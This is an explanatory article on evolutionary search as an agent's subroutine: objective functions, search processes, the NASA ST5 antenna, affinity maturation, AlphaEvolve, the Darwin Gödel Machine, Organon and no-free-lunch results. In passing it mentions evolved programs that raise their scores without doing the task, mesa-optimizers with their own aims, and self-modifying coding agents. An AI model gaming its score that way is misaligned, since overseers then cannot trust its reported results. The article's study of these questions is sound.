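# Evolutionary subroutines in AI agents: objective functions, search processes and whose goal is served

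## What does it mean for an agent to run evolution as a subroutine?

An evolutionary subroutine is a loop of variation, scoring and selection that an agent runs as a means to its own goal. An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its situation and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, an engineering team or an AI system. In programming, a *subroutine* is a self-contained piece of code that a larger program calls to do a particular job and return a result. An agent with an evolutionary subroutine generates many possible answers, tests them, breeds new ones from the best and takes the final result, rather than working out an answer directly.

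Engineers have used such loops for decades. Antenna designers took them up in the early 1990s, and in some current systems a language model proposes the variations. AI safety researchers are also interested in them because an agent that runs such a loop contains several things that people are tempted to call its goal: what the agent wants, the rule it uses to score possible answers, and the search's tendency to push towards high scores. The surviving answers may also have aims of their own if they are the kind of thing that can have aims, as a computer program might be but an antenna is not.

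### The loop

Three terms are enough to describe how the search works. A *candidate* is one item under test, such as a design, a program or a plan. The *objective function* is the rule that gives each candidate a score; in evolutionary search people usually call it the fitness function. The *search process* is the procedure that decides which candidates to generate, test and keep. An evolutionary search process, stripped down, looks like this:

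```
population = a set of random candidates
score every candidate with the objective function
repeat:
    children   = altered copies and recombinations of the population   (variation)
    score every child with the objective function                      (scoring)
    population = the best scorers among population and children        (selection)
until the stopping rule applies
return the best-scoring candidate
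```

The initial population is usually random, so nearly all of it is bad. Variation can be mutation, which copies a candidate with a random change, or crossover, which joins parts of two parents. Selection can be as simple as in the pseudocode, or looser. In *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019) evolved controllers, each a list of sixteen numbers, to steer a simulated robot through a maze. They picked each parent by drawing five candidates at random and taking the best, and they copied the two top scorers into the next generation unchanged.

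No step in the loop involves foresight. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes natural evolution as the degenerate case of design-and-test in which intelligence is zero, because mutations are random and future events with no immediate consequence have no effect. The same is true of the program above, so whatever the programmer knows about the problem has to enter through the objective function or the choice of what forms a candidate may take.

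### One antenna, four things

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission is a well-documented example. Its three satellites, each about half a metre across and 25 kilograms in weight, were to measure the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetosphere. Each needed two antennas. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes how the engineers evolved one, as does later work by Linden, Hornby and colleagues. The agent here was the engineering team, but the analysis would be the same if an AI system had done the team's job.

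The *intended goal* is what the agent wants the search to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. In this case, most of it was written down. The antenna's gain (its signal strength in a given direction, compared with an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions) had to be at least 0 decibels everywhere between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical. Its voltage standing wave ratio, a measure of how much signal is reflected where the antenna meets its feed, had to stay below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency. The antenna also had to weigh under 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. The purpose of these requirements was to let the satellites exchange data with the ground.

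The *objective function* was a formula. In one of the two algorithms that Lohn and colleagues ran, a design scored

F = V × G × O

and lower was better. V combined the two standing wave ratios, with an extra penalty for values above 1.15 and 1.25 and no credit for going below 1.1. G started at 1 and grew by a tenth of the shortfall for every sampled direction in which the gain fell below 0.5 decibels. O also started at 1, and grew by 0.1 for every direction in which the gain fell below 0.01. An electromagnetic simulator supplied the values. To allow for imprecise manufacture, the program scored each design several times with small random errors in the joints and the wire thickness, and kept the worst score.

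This formula differs from the list of requirements. It has no term for mass, and it leaves out the higher gains that the mission had listed as desired but not required. Its target is 0.5 decibels, where the specification required 0, to leave some headroom for simulation error. The engineers also simulated the top of the spacecraft as an infinite metal plane, because modelling the real craft took too much computing. They rechecked finished designs on a plane of the true size and tested the built antenna in a chamber. These were sensible engineering decisions, but a different team would have made some of them differently.

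The *search process* evolved a population of 200 designs with a mutation rate of 50%. Each candidate was a small program of drawing commands (add a wire, rotate) that described one arm of the antenna, and the software copied that arm three times to complete the antenna. A run ended after 100 generations, or sooner if the best score had not changed for 40 generations or the average score for 10. The computers took about ten hours to produce the initial design, according to a NASA statement that SpaceNews published.

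The *products* were antennas. The best, ST5-3-10, was a tangle of bent, branching wire that met the requirements in the test chamber. Lohn and colleagues judged that expert designers would probably not have come up with it.

Each of the four can change while the other three stay the same. In this mission, the goal changed while ST5-3-10 was going through flight tests. A change of vehicle put the mission into a much lower orbit, so the antenna now also had to work overhead, with a gain of at least −5 decibels within 40 degrees of the vertical. The formula, the software and the antenna were unchanged, so ST5-3-10 would have received the same score as before, but it was now unacceptable because its four symmetrical arms leave a dead spot straight up. The team then rewrote the formula, giving each angle its own target and weight and adding a term for smooth coverage. It also restricted the candidates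 to a single unbranched arm, partly because branches had proved hard to build accurately. In less than a month the team had a new antenna, which flew in March 2006.

The robot in the maze shows the effect of changing only the objective function more clearly than the antenna does. The goal throughout is for the robot to reach a particular square. When each controller is scored by how close its robot ends up to that square, evolution produces robots that sit behind a wall, close to the target in a straight line but far from it by any open route. Sipper and colleagues also ran novelty search, an existing method that keeps the same evolutionary algorithm but scores each robot by the average distance from its endpoint to the fifteen nearest endpoints of other robots, present and past. The search solved the maze with this score, even though the score makes no reference to the target. The same three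 researchers had put the lesson in the title of an earlier editorial, *To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function* (Sipper, Urbanowicz and Moore, 2018).

You can change only the search process by using a different method, or just a different population size. A hill-climber, which makes random changes to a single design and keeps the improvements, could have used the same formula F, and Linden and colleagues did use one alongside evolution for a later satellite antenna. The products can differ between runs even when everything else is fixed, because each run starts from random designs. The team ran evolution many times and picked the best antenna.

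Rewriting the formula also has no effect on an antenna that has already been built. An antenna has no aims, but if the candidates had been programs, a survivor might itself have searched for options that score high on an objective of its own (researchers call such a product a mesa-optimizer). That objective would have needed separate treatment from the team's goal and from F.

### Selection inside the body

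Yudkowsky remarked that natural evolution cannot try out ten different livers in one body and keep the one that works best; it has to try out ten different humans. He acknowledged in a footnote that the immune system is an exception.

The exception is affinity maturation, the process by which antibodies come to bind their target more strongly in the weeks after an infection or vaccination. The target, called an antigen, is typically a molecule from a virus or bacterium. B cells, a type of white blood cell, carry antibodies on their surface as receptors, and each cell has its own version. Affinity maturation happens in germinal centres, structures that form in lymph nodes and similar tissue during an immune response. *Germinal Center Selection and Plasma Cell Differentiation* (Sprumont and Bannard, 2026) reviews the process in enough detail to compare it with the pseudocode.

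The initial population comes from the bone marrow, where developing B cells shuffle segments of their antibody genes so that, for almost any new antigen, a few will bind it at least weakly. Roughly 50 to 200 lineages seed a germinal centre. As the cells divide, an enzyme mutates their antibody genes at about one change per thousand DNA letters, which gives each daughter cell roughly a two-thirds chance of at least one mutation. The mutations arise without regard to their effect. Perhaps 1–2% improve binding, around 15% weaken it, and around 30% damage the receptor itself.

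Cells with broken receptors die early, before their binding is tested. The rest move to a neighbouring zone where stationary cells hold antigen on their surfaces. A B cell has to tear some of this antigen loose and display fragments of it to helper T cells, another type of white blood cell. B cells that display more fragments get more help, so they divide more in the next round. A full cycle takes about 24 hours. Within a week or two, binding often improves by a factor of tens or hundreds. Some cells leave the cycle as plasma cells, which secrete the antibody, or as memory cells, which remain in reserve for a later infection.

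Immunologists disagree about how help selects B cells. In the prevailing account, help works as a gate, and a cell that gets too little dies instead of dividing again. Sprumont and Bannard think it works more like fuel, determining how many times a cell divides but not whether it re-enters the cycle. In their group's experiments on mice, B cells that could no longer display antigen fragments re-entered the cycle anyway. They admit that this part of their model is not yet widely accepted and rests largely on a single study. Either account fits the loop, because in a program the gate would be a cut-off score and the fuel would be breeding in proportion to score.

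The nearest thing to an objective function in a germinal centre is the amount of antigen a cell captures and displays, together with the help it receives as a result. That amount depends on affinity, the strength of binding, which nothing in the germinal centre measures in the way a laboratory does. It also depends on how many receptors can bind the antigen at once, on the angle of approach, and on whether antibodies from earlier rounds already cover the site. Those antibodies are products of the search that alter its scoring, which does not happen in the antenna case.

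This looseness is visible in the plasma cells that germinal centres produce. Bannard's group found that, in mice with influenza, newly made plasma cells carried antibodies whose affinities spanned two to three orders of magnitude, about the same range as among B cells still in the germinal centre.

Sprumont and Bannard take protection against infection to be what evolution favoured, so capturing antigen is not the purpose of the process either. A B cell cannot detect whether an antibody binding the same site would disable the virus. The same four things can therefore be distinguished here too: protection corresponds to the intended goal, captured antigen and T-cell help to the score, mutation and division to the search, and plasma cells and memory cells to the products.

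### What makes the loop a subroutine

Variation and selection also occur in nature, where no agent runs them or started them for a purpose. Sipper and colleagues describe open-ended natural evolution as having no externally imposed fitness criterion, only an implicit one that arguably amounts to survivability.

An evolutionary loop is an agent's subroutine when the agent starts it, sets its scoring, can stop it, and decides what to do with the result. NASA's engineers began the runs to meet a specification, wrote the scoring formula, set the stopping rule, and chose one antenna from many runs for testing. When the orbit changed, they dropped that antenna, ST5-3-10, even though it had the best score. Selection counts as *directed evolution* if an intelligent agent chooses the variations, the tests or both. The team chose the tests, so their runs qualify even though the mutations were blind.

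Yudkowsky imagined an AI in the same position. It organises a tournament among altered copies of itself, purely as a subgoal, and wants the tournament only if it expects more capable successors without damage to the goal that the tournament serves. Control of the subroutine can also be divided. In the language-model system described in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one model edits the search procedure and sets its budget and stopping conditions but cannot access the inside of the scoring program. Strictly speaking, the agent running the subroutine is therefore the model and its builders together.

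Germinal centres meet the conditions more loosely. Antigen triggers them, and there are good reasons not to run them all the time. *Regulatory T cell epitope content in human antibodies decreases during maturation* points out that the process uses energy and can produce antibodies against the body's own tissue.

The body also adjusts the search while it runs. Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, studied bursts in which the descendants of one successful B cell take over a whole germinal centre, dividing many times with no test of binding in between. At the usual mutation rate, ten divisions would leave about 18 of 1,024 cells with the original sequence for the heavy chain, one of the two kinds of protein chain in an antibody. In twelve bursts in mice, about a third of the sampled cells on average still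 had the original sequence. When the researchers forced B cells to divide rapidly, mutation stopped for about two days and then resumed at a near-normal rate.

No one in the body decides how to score candidates, when to stop or how to use the products. Natural selection fixed the scoring over the history of the species, and the other two are also built-in reactions. Affinity maturation is therefore good evidence that selection can work as a component of a larger system, but much weaker evidence about an agent that can examine its scoring rule, compare it with its goal and rewrite it, as the NASA team did.

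The first practical question is whether an agent that can think should use many blind tries at all. The others concern the differences between the four things: how far the search process shapes what it finds, what happens when a high score no longer serves the goal, and whether a product can acquire aims that the agent never had. Once the four are separated, it is also no longer obvious which of them people mean when they say that a search process or a trained network has a goal.

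## When does it pay an agent to select among many tries instead of thinking harder?

A reasoning agent with a fixed amount of computation can think longer about one answer, or it can produce many answers quickly and keep the one that tests best. Yudkowsky gives a numerical example in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He later disavowed much of that document, but the example does not depend on the rest of it. An AI has 1,000 units of computation for improving a component, and testing each proposed change takes 10. It can put 990 units of thought into a single proposal, make ten proposals with 90 units each, make fifty with 10 each, or test a hundred blind changes.

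He left the problem in words, but it is easy to formalise. Call the budget B, the cost of a test t and the thought behind each try c, and let p(c) be the chance that a try with that much thought succeeds. The agent can afford n tries, where n(c + t) = B. If the tries succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p(c))^n

and the agent should choose c to make this as large as possible. Everything then depends on how p(c) grows with c. Suppose that 990 units of thought give a 0.5 chance of success. If 90 units give 0.1, ten tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, and beat the single long attempt. If 90 units give only 0.05, ten tries reach 0.40 and lose.

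| Number of tries | Thought per try | Chance per try needed to equal one long attempt at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.7% |

The bar for blind variation is low: a success rate of 1–2%, like that of mutations in a germinal centre, would clear it.

More generally, taking logarithms shows that the best c maximises −ln(1 − p(c)) / (c + t). When p(c) is small, this is roughly p(c) / (c + t), the chance of success per unit of computation, so longer thought is worthwhile only while it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than it raises the computation per try. The best c does not depend on the total budget, so on these assumptions an agent with ten times the computation should make ten times as many tries of the same length.

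Yudkowsky suspected that p(c) rises steeply. He asked whether it would be more efficient to give a problem to one human or to ten chimpanzees with the same total brain weight. Ten chimpanzees do badly at most human problems however many answers they produce. In other words, p(c) stays near zero until c is fairly large. He also warned against reasoning from human teams. People cannot merge their brains, so an organisation can apply more intelligence to a problem only by adding people, whereas a program might use all its computation on one line of thought.

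### What moves the balance

Every try has to be tested, so the computation a test takes affects how much thought is worth putting into each try. If a test takes 10,000 units of computation, 990 units of thought beforehand add only about a tenth to the total, and it would be foolish to skip them. But the same amount of thought before a 1-unit test makes the try take 991 times as much computation. Yudkowsky applied this to evolving whole AIs, arguing that running a mutant AI through a full set of practical problems takes so much computation that the parent might as well apply its full intelligence to every mutation. He thought blind changes became practical only for something about the size of a single function, and even there he would have let the AI stop and think when the search got stuck.

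Small components also need fewer tries because an agent can test them separately. Suppose a design has ten parts and a blind try gets any given part right one time in ten. An agent that can test only whole designs, and learns only whether everything works, needs ten billion tries on average. An agent that can test each part separately needs about ten tries per part, or a hundred in all. Natural evolution lacks this advantage because it cannot try ten livers in one body. But separate testing requires an objective function for each part, and an agent can write one only if the part has a clearly defined job.

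The formula also assumes that every try starts from scratch, as in repeated guessing, but an evolutionary loop builds later candidates from the better earlier ones. If the score in the ten-part example counted the correct parts, the agent could keep each success and work on the rest, even if it tested only whole designs. The chance of success per try would then rise as the search went on. This works only if partial successes score better than failures and can be extended into complete solutions.

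Correlated errors weaken the case for many tries. The figure of 0.65 depends on the tenth try being as likely to succeed after nine failures as the first was. But ten short attempts by the same agent may all start from the same wrong idea. Suppose a 90-unit attempt has no chance of success on half of the problems and a 0.2 chance on the other half. The average is still 0.1, but ten tries succeed with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 0.45, so the long attempt is the better choice. If the errors are perfectly correlated, ten tries are worth no more than one. One advantage of random mutation is that its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's.

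### A tool for infant AIs

Yudkowsky thought his contemporaries venerated blind evolution. He granted that evolved programs sometimes beat human ones, but only because a computer can run a billion mutate-and-test operations and no human has the patience for a billion attempts at design. He thought a billion tested human attempts would win easily, and that a sufficiently fast AI could be the first to make that many attempts, using real intelligence to choose each mutation.

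He doubted that a capable AI would want to use directed evolution on large components. The larger the component, the more thought each change deserves, and that thought gives the whole process more foresight. "Directed evolution is a tool of infant AIs," he wrote, meaning systems with so little intelligence that they need many near-blind tries to get anything done. He found it hard to imagine a mature AI using directed evolution for anything bigger than a quicksort, a standard sorting routine that takes a few lines of code. He added that not everyone agreed.

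One prediction is that intelligent variations will displace blind ones as AI systems improve. Another is that mature systems will largely stop generating many candidates and selecting among them. The evidence since 2025 is very different for the two predictions.

### Letting a language model write the mutations

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but uses language models to write the new programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of models that improve an algorithm by editing its code directly. The user supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is the objective function. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system then samples earlier programs from a database and puts them into prompts, and a model responds with a modification.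 The system compiles and scores the new program, and adds it to the database only if it is correct and ranks near the top. The ranking also depends on features such as the program's length and complexity, to stop the population from becoming too uniform.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, is a method for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, credits AlphaEvolve with successes on thirteen mathematical problems, on variants of matrix multiplication and on a handful of practical problems at Google. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system built on the same idea, had succeeded on four mathematical problems. Mathematicians including Terence Tao later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered best-known solutions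 and improved on several.

The variations in AlphaEvolve are far from blind, because the model reads the better programs and the user's description of the problem before it "mutates" the programs, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) puts it. People also do a lot of thinking that no computation budget records. The t in the formula covers running a test but not inventing it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months discovering which constraints and which scoring would guide the system towards valid solutions.

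The candidates in the Darwin Gödel Machine are coding agents. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started from one agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring high scorers that have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified version, its child, joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Only the software around the language model changes.

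The testing is staged to save computation. Every child agent attempts ten programming tasks, and those that pass attempt fifty more. On SWE-bench Verified, one of the two benchmarks, only the most promising agents go on to a total of 200. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

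OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The absolute scores therefore mean little, but the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also improved on Polyglot, which was not used in the search. It scored 28.9% there, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

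Zhang, Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. When the original agent, rather than the improved agents, wrote all the modifications, progress tapered off early. When each new agent had to build on the latest working version, with no archive to return to, one bad modification held back everything after it. The line of descent to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. The system needed to keep such candidates because it could not perfectly foresee which ones would lead to better agents. A full run took about two weeks.

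### Fixed procedures and agents that steer the search

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine use language models to generate variations but keep the rest of the loop fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the agents can't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* calls this *procedure-based evolution*, in which a predefined outer loop selects, generates, scores and updates in the same way throughout. In *agent-based evolution*, a general-purpose agent looks at the results so far and decides each round what to do next, such as writing another candidate, building a tool or studying why the last ten candidates failed.

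One study compared fixed search procedures with agents that worked freely. Each ran for up to 100 rounds on the task of writing the fastest possible program for a simulated processor, and the study reported the best of three runs. Using the same language model, GPT-5.4, a fixed procedure called OpenEvolve got the program down to 2,464 processor cycles, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex, working freely, reached 1,667 by the fourth round and did not improve after that. The fixed procedures tended to level off when their methods for choosing and changing candidates stopped producing gains. Free agents often made fast early progress because they could run and debug code, but some stopped trying once improvements became hard to find.

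Their own system, whose supervising model edits the search but cannot see inside the scoring program, combines the two. The supervisor can revise either a fixed procedure or the instructions of a searching agent, then lets the search run for a stretch before stepping in again. The system's best result, 1,138 cycles, came in round 99. The methods had the same limit on rounds but spent different amounts, with an average round costing $1.23 for this system, $0.57 for OpenEvolve and $0.96 for Codex.

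*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) has a single agent supervise its own search. The paper fixes the starting program, the official scoring function and the number of candidates. The agent can rewrite everything else, including how it selects parents, how it produces variations, which candidates survive and how it decides on further changes. It chooses how many candidates to try before the next review, runs the search, examines the results and then continues or revises its method.

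In one programming-contest problem about stacking boxes, the agent found that large redesigns had succeeded only when the parent program was shorter than about 27 kilobytes. Its survival rule kept the highest scorers and had been discarding those short programs, so the agent changed the rule to protect the best of them. On another problem, a reversed survival rule had been keeping the five weakest candidates. The agent noticed, corrected the rule and revived a discarded program, and the eventual winner descended from that program.

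Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other evolutionary systems on 21 tasks. All four used the same main language model and had 100 candidates per task. Organon came first on all ten contest problems, and its average score on test cases not used in the search was 20.5% above that of the next best system. It also produced the fastest code on three of four GPU programming tasks. It won on one of three mathematical constructions and lost on the other two. On four problems in computer-systems design, it won or tied, with mostly tiny margins.

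It is not yet clear how much of this comes from the revisions. On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the agent first revised its method. But the first revision typically came after only four of the 100 candidates, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point even without a revision. Ahmed and colleagues list controlled ablations as future work.

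Steering the search also uses part of the budget. If it takes m units, the constraint becomes m + n(c + t) = B, which leaves less for candidates. The Organon comparison equalised n but not B, so the agent's deliberation about its own method did not count against its budget.

### Selection and thought at equal cost

A direct test of Yudkowsky's question would give one long attempt and a selection loop the same amount of computation. Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor Organon was tested this way. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result, from work by Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada. With a fixed number of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), reasoning more deeply about each candidate worked better than generating more candidates. That supports Yudkowsky, but it covers a single task,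 and both approaches used evolution.

Oved and colleagues asked whether evolution beats independent tries when both use the same amount of computation. They analysed 600 logged runs, covering three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt has to include the program being edited and some of its predecessors. An independent try, which starts from the task description alone, used 4,000 to 6,000. Researchers usually compare the methods at equal numbers of proposals, which gives evolution roughly six times the computation.

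When evolution and independent tries used the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system, not counting programs that raised their scores without doing the task. It was 23–28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good arrangement keeps producing improvements on this problem, while a fresh try is almost as good on the other four tasks. These figures may understate evolution's advantage, because its scores were still rising at the cut-off, when those of independent tries had nearly stopped.

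*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In four kinds of task, under equal limits on money, evaluations or time, either random sampling or a simple sequence of tries did at least as well as a purpose-built evolutionary system. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) provides a counter-example, in which the task was to write programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals each, evolution kept improving, while plain prompting gained little after the first few draws. But this comparison measured effort by counting proposals, a method Oved and colleagues object to.

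An earlier paper from the same group, *Evolution or Illusion* (2026), shows where the simple formula fails. It treats each complete evolutionary run as one try and examines whether a budget is better spent on more runs or longer ones. According to the formula, the best run length should not depend on the total budget, but in the experiments it varied with the budget, the task and the system. One likely reason is that real scores come in degrees, so on a small budget, short runs can reach a decent score even if they would never reach an excellent one.

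Evolutionary systems also waste much of their computation. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines of code added during runs were exact copies of lines the same run had already deleted, and that this share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. On mathematical tasks, taking a program from the middle of a run and tuning its numerical settings with a standard method often matched the final result. Better memory of past edits, combined with such tuning, would apparently replace a good part of the search.

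Yudkowsky's first prediction, that a fast enough mind could run tournaments with intelligent mutations, has held up well. AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Organon are all such tournaments, and researchers are still putting more intelligence into each mutation. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model that edits an agent two records to compare instead of one, either of the same agent on two tasks or of two agents on the same task. In their simulations, where every edit used the same resources, this sped up progress whenever the second record made a successful repair more likely. They set the size of that benefit by hand, so the simulations cannot show that real models get it. In their experiment with real agents, an agent's Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%.

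The second prediction has failed if today's language models count as mature, because their candidates are whole programs and whole coding agents, far more complex than a quicksort. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that these models are still infants. Zhang, Hu and colleagues come close to agreeing when they say that their system needs so much computation because language models cannot yet reason as well as expert programmers. But if an infant is any AI that still gains from selection, nothing could count against the prediction. A testable version is that, at equal cost, the advantage of selection over one long attempt shrinks as models improve. Testing it would require the same comparison on several generations of models. Oved and colleagues found that the advantage of evolution over independent tries varies from model to model, but that is a different comparison, and they did not set out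 to measure a trend.

There is reason to expect even very capable agents to keep using some selection. More thought helps when the answer follows from what the agent already knows, and often it doesn't. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a testing tool that helps an agent in one setup and confuses it in another. If the agent can't work out in advance which will happen, p(c) levels off below 1 however large c becomes, and beyond that point the only way to improve the odds is to try something else. A capable agent would use each result to choose its next try, which is closer to ordinary experimental work than to breeding, but it would still be generating candidates, testing them and keeping the best.

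## Do two searches with the same objective find the same things?

An agent that has decided to search still has to choose a search method. Two searches with the same objective function and starting candidate can return different answers, as a very small example can show.

Let the candidates be the sixteen strings of four bits. The string 1111 scores 4. Any other string scores 3 minus its number of ones, so 0000 scores 3, 0100 scores 2, 0110 scores 1 and 0111 scores 0. Steepest-ascent climbing scores the four strings that differ from the current one by a single bit, moves to the best of them if it improves the score, and otherwise stops. From 0111 and the other three strings with three ones, it moves to 1111, because no other flip gains as much. A climb that starts at 1111 stays there. From every other string, only flips that remove a one improve the score, so the climb ends at 0000, where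 every flip lowers the score. Climbing therefore finds the best string from 5 of the 16 starts and the second-best from the other 11. Exhaustive search, which scores all sixteen strings, always finds 1111.

Even a small change to the climbing rule can affect how often the search succeeds. If the climber takes a random improving flip instead of the best one, it gets from 0111 to 1111 only a quarter of the time, because removing any of the three ones also raises the score. Its overall chance of success falls from 5/16 to 2/16.

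If we join five such blocks into a string of twenty bits and add up their scores, steepest-ascent climbing reaches the maximum only if it starts in the right place in all five blocks, which happens with probability (5/16)^5, or about 0.3%. Exhaustive search still works, but there are 1,048,576 strings to score. A third option is to restart the climb from a random string after each failure. This takes about 336 climbs on average, with about 146 evaluations each, or about 49,000 evaluations in total. Exhaustive search in random order needs about 524,000 on average, if both searches stop as soon as they reach the maximum score of 20.

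### No free lunch

The restarting climber wins because the scores have a pattern that climbing can use. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that no search has an advantage over any other when results are averaged over all possible objective functions.

Their setting is a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. A problem is any function f from X to Y. A search algorithm is a rule that takes the candidates scored so far, with their scores, and picks a candidate that it has not yet scored. It learns nothing else about f. Its performance after m evaluations can depend only on the list of m scores it has obtained. The theorem states that for any two algorithms a and b, any m, and any list y of m scores,

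number of functions on which a obtains y = number of functions on which b obtains y

So if every function counts equally, all algorithms have the same average performance, however it is measured. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates this in terms of probability. For a uniformly random function f, the list of scores has the same distribution for every algorithm.

The reason is simple for an algorithm that makes no random choices. A list of m scores determines which m candidates the algorithm looked at. The function must take the listed values at those candidates and can take any value in Y at the rest, so |Y|^(|X| − m) functions produce that list, whichever algorithm is used. With four-bit strings and scores from 0 to 4, there are about 153 billion functions, and any list of three scores comes from about 1.2 billion of them. Over this whole set, knowing the score of 0111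 doesn't help predict the score of 1111, so climbing is no better at finding the maximum than a rule that always moves downhill.

*Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) objects that almost all practical algorithms revisit candidates, which the theorem does not allow for. Wolpert and Macready had dealt with this by counting only distinct evaluations, and a program can avoid repeats by recording what it has tried. But the theorem leaves out repeated evaluations and running time, which can differ greatly between algorithms.

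A more serious question is whether real problems resemble a uniform draw from all functions. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint discuss a sharper version of the theorem that applies to any set of equally likely functions. All algorithms perform equally on the set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always produces a function in the set. The four-bit function above has 50,450,400 distinct shuffles. Averaged over all of them, every search that avoids repeats needs 8.5 evaluations to find the string that scores 4, but the searches differ on the original function alone.

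Sets closed under permutation are rare. There are 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four candidates, and only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of these functions are closed. This isn't decisive, because the problems people care about are not a random set and might be among the 31. A better argument is that real problems usually define which candidates are neighbours, and limit how sharply the score can change between neighbours or how many local optima there can be. Igel and Toussaint show that sets defined by such limits are not closed, because some shuffles violate the limits. They also extend the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All algorithms then perform equally on average only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other are equally likely, which is very implausible for antenna design.

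The theorem therefore leaves room for one search to be better than another at designing antennas. The advantage comes from a match between the order in which the search tries candidates and the way antenna scores are arranged, and it will not carry over to all other problems. For this reason, Wolpert and Macready warn against generalising from results on a few test problems. An agent that picks a search process is relying on an assumption about what kind of problem it has.

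### Deceptive scores

An objective function is deceptive when following improvements in the score leads a search away from the best candidate. The four-bit function is deceptive for a climber that flips one bit at a time. An exhaustive search finds the best candidate whatever the scores are, so whether a function is deceptive depends on the search's moves as well as on the scores.

Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *Selecting for Selection*, compared five rules for deciding which candidates survive, using the same objective function and the same mutations for each. They evolved populations of 50 sixteen-bit strings for 2,000 generations. In each generation, every string produced a mutated copy. The copy replaced a randomly chosen member of the population if it did at least as well as that member under the survival rule.

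There were three objective functions, each with a maximum of 32. The smooth one is twice the number of ones. The random one gives each string a score unrelated to those of its neighbours. The deceptive one gives points for matches between neighbouring bits, neighbouring pairs, neighbouring groups of four and the two halves. Only the strings of all zeros and all ones get 32. Eight zeros followed by eight ones get 24, but changing any single bit lowers the score by 7. A lineage that never accepts a lower score can leave this string only by changing at least eight bits at once.

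| Survival rule | Smooth | Random | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 32.0 | 22.7 | 22.0 |
| Higher score, with no credit above 16 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 17.2 |
| More different from its nearest neighbours | 15.8 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Chance | 16.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Learned rule | 32.0 | 31.7 | 32.0 |

The figures are average scores of the final populations. The learned rule is a small neural network that ranks strings by their score, age, difference from other strings and a few other features. Frans and colleagues trained it by running complete evolutionary searches with slightly different versions of the network and shifting it towards the versions that produced better final populations. On the random and deceptive functions, the trained networks gave higher ranks to unusual strings early in the search and to high-scoring strings later.

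The comparison favors the learned rule because the researchers trained a separate network for each kind of function, and the deceptive function was the same in training and in testing. In no-free-lunch terms, training had put knowledge of the problem into the search. Each run also produced 100,000 offspring, but there are only 65,536 strings of sixteen bits, so checking every string would always have found a best one with fewer evaluations. Still, the results show how much can depend on the survival rule alone.

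### Novelty search and the mazes

Selecting for difference did about as badly as chance in those experiments, partly because the researchers measured success by the average score of the final population. Selecting only for difference doesn't preserve good strings once they are found, which lowers that average. The method does much better when finding one good candidate is enough.

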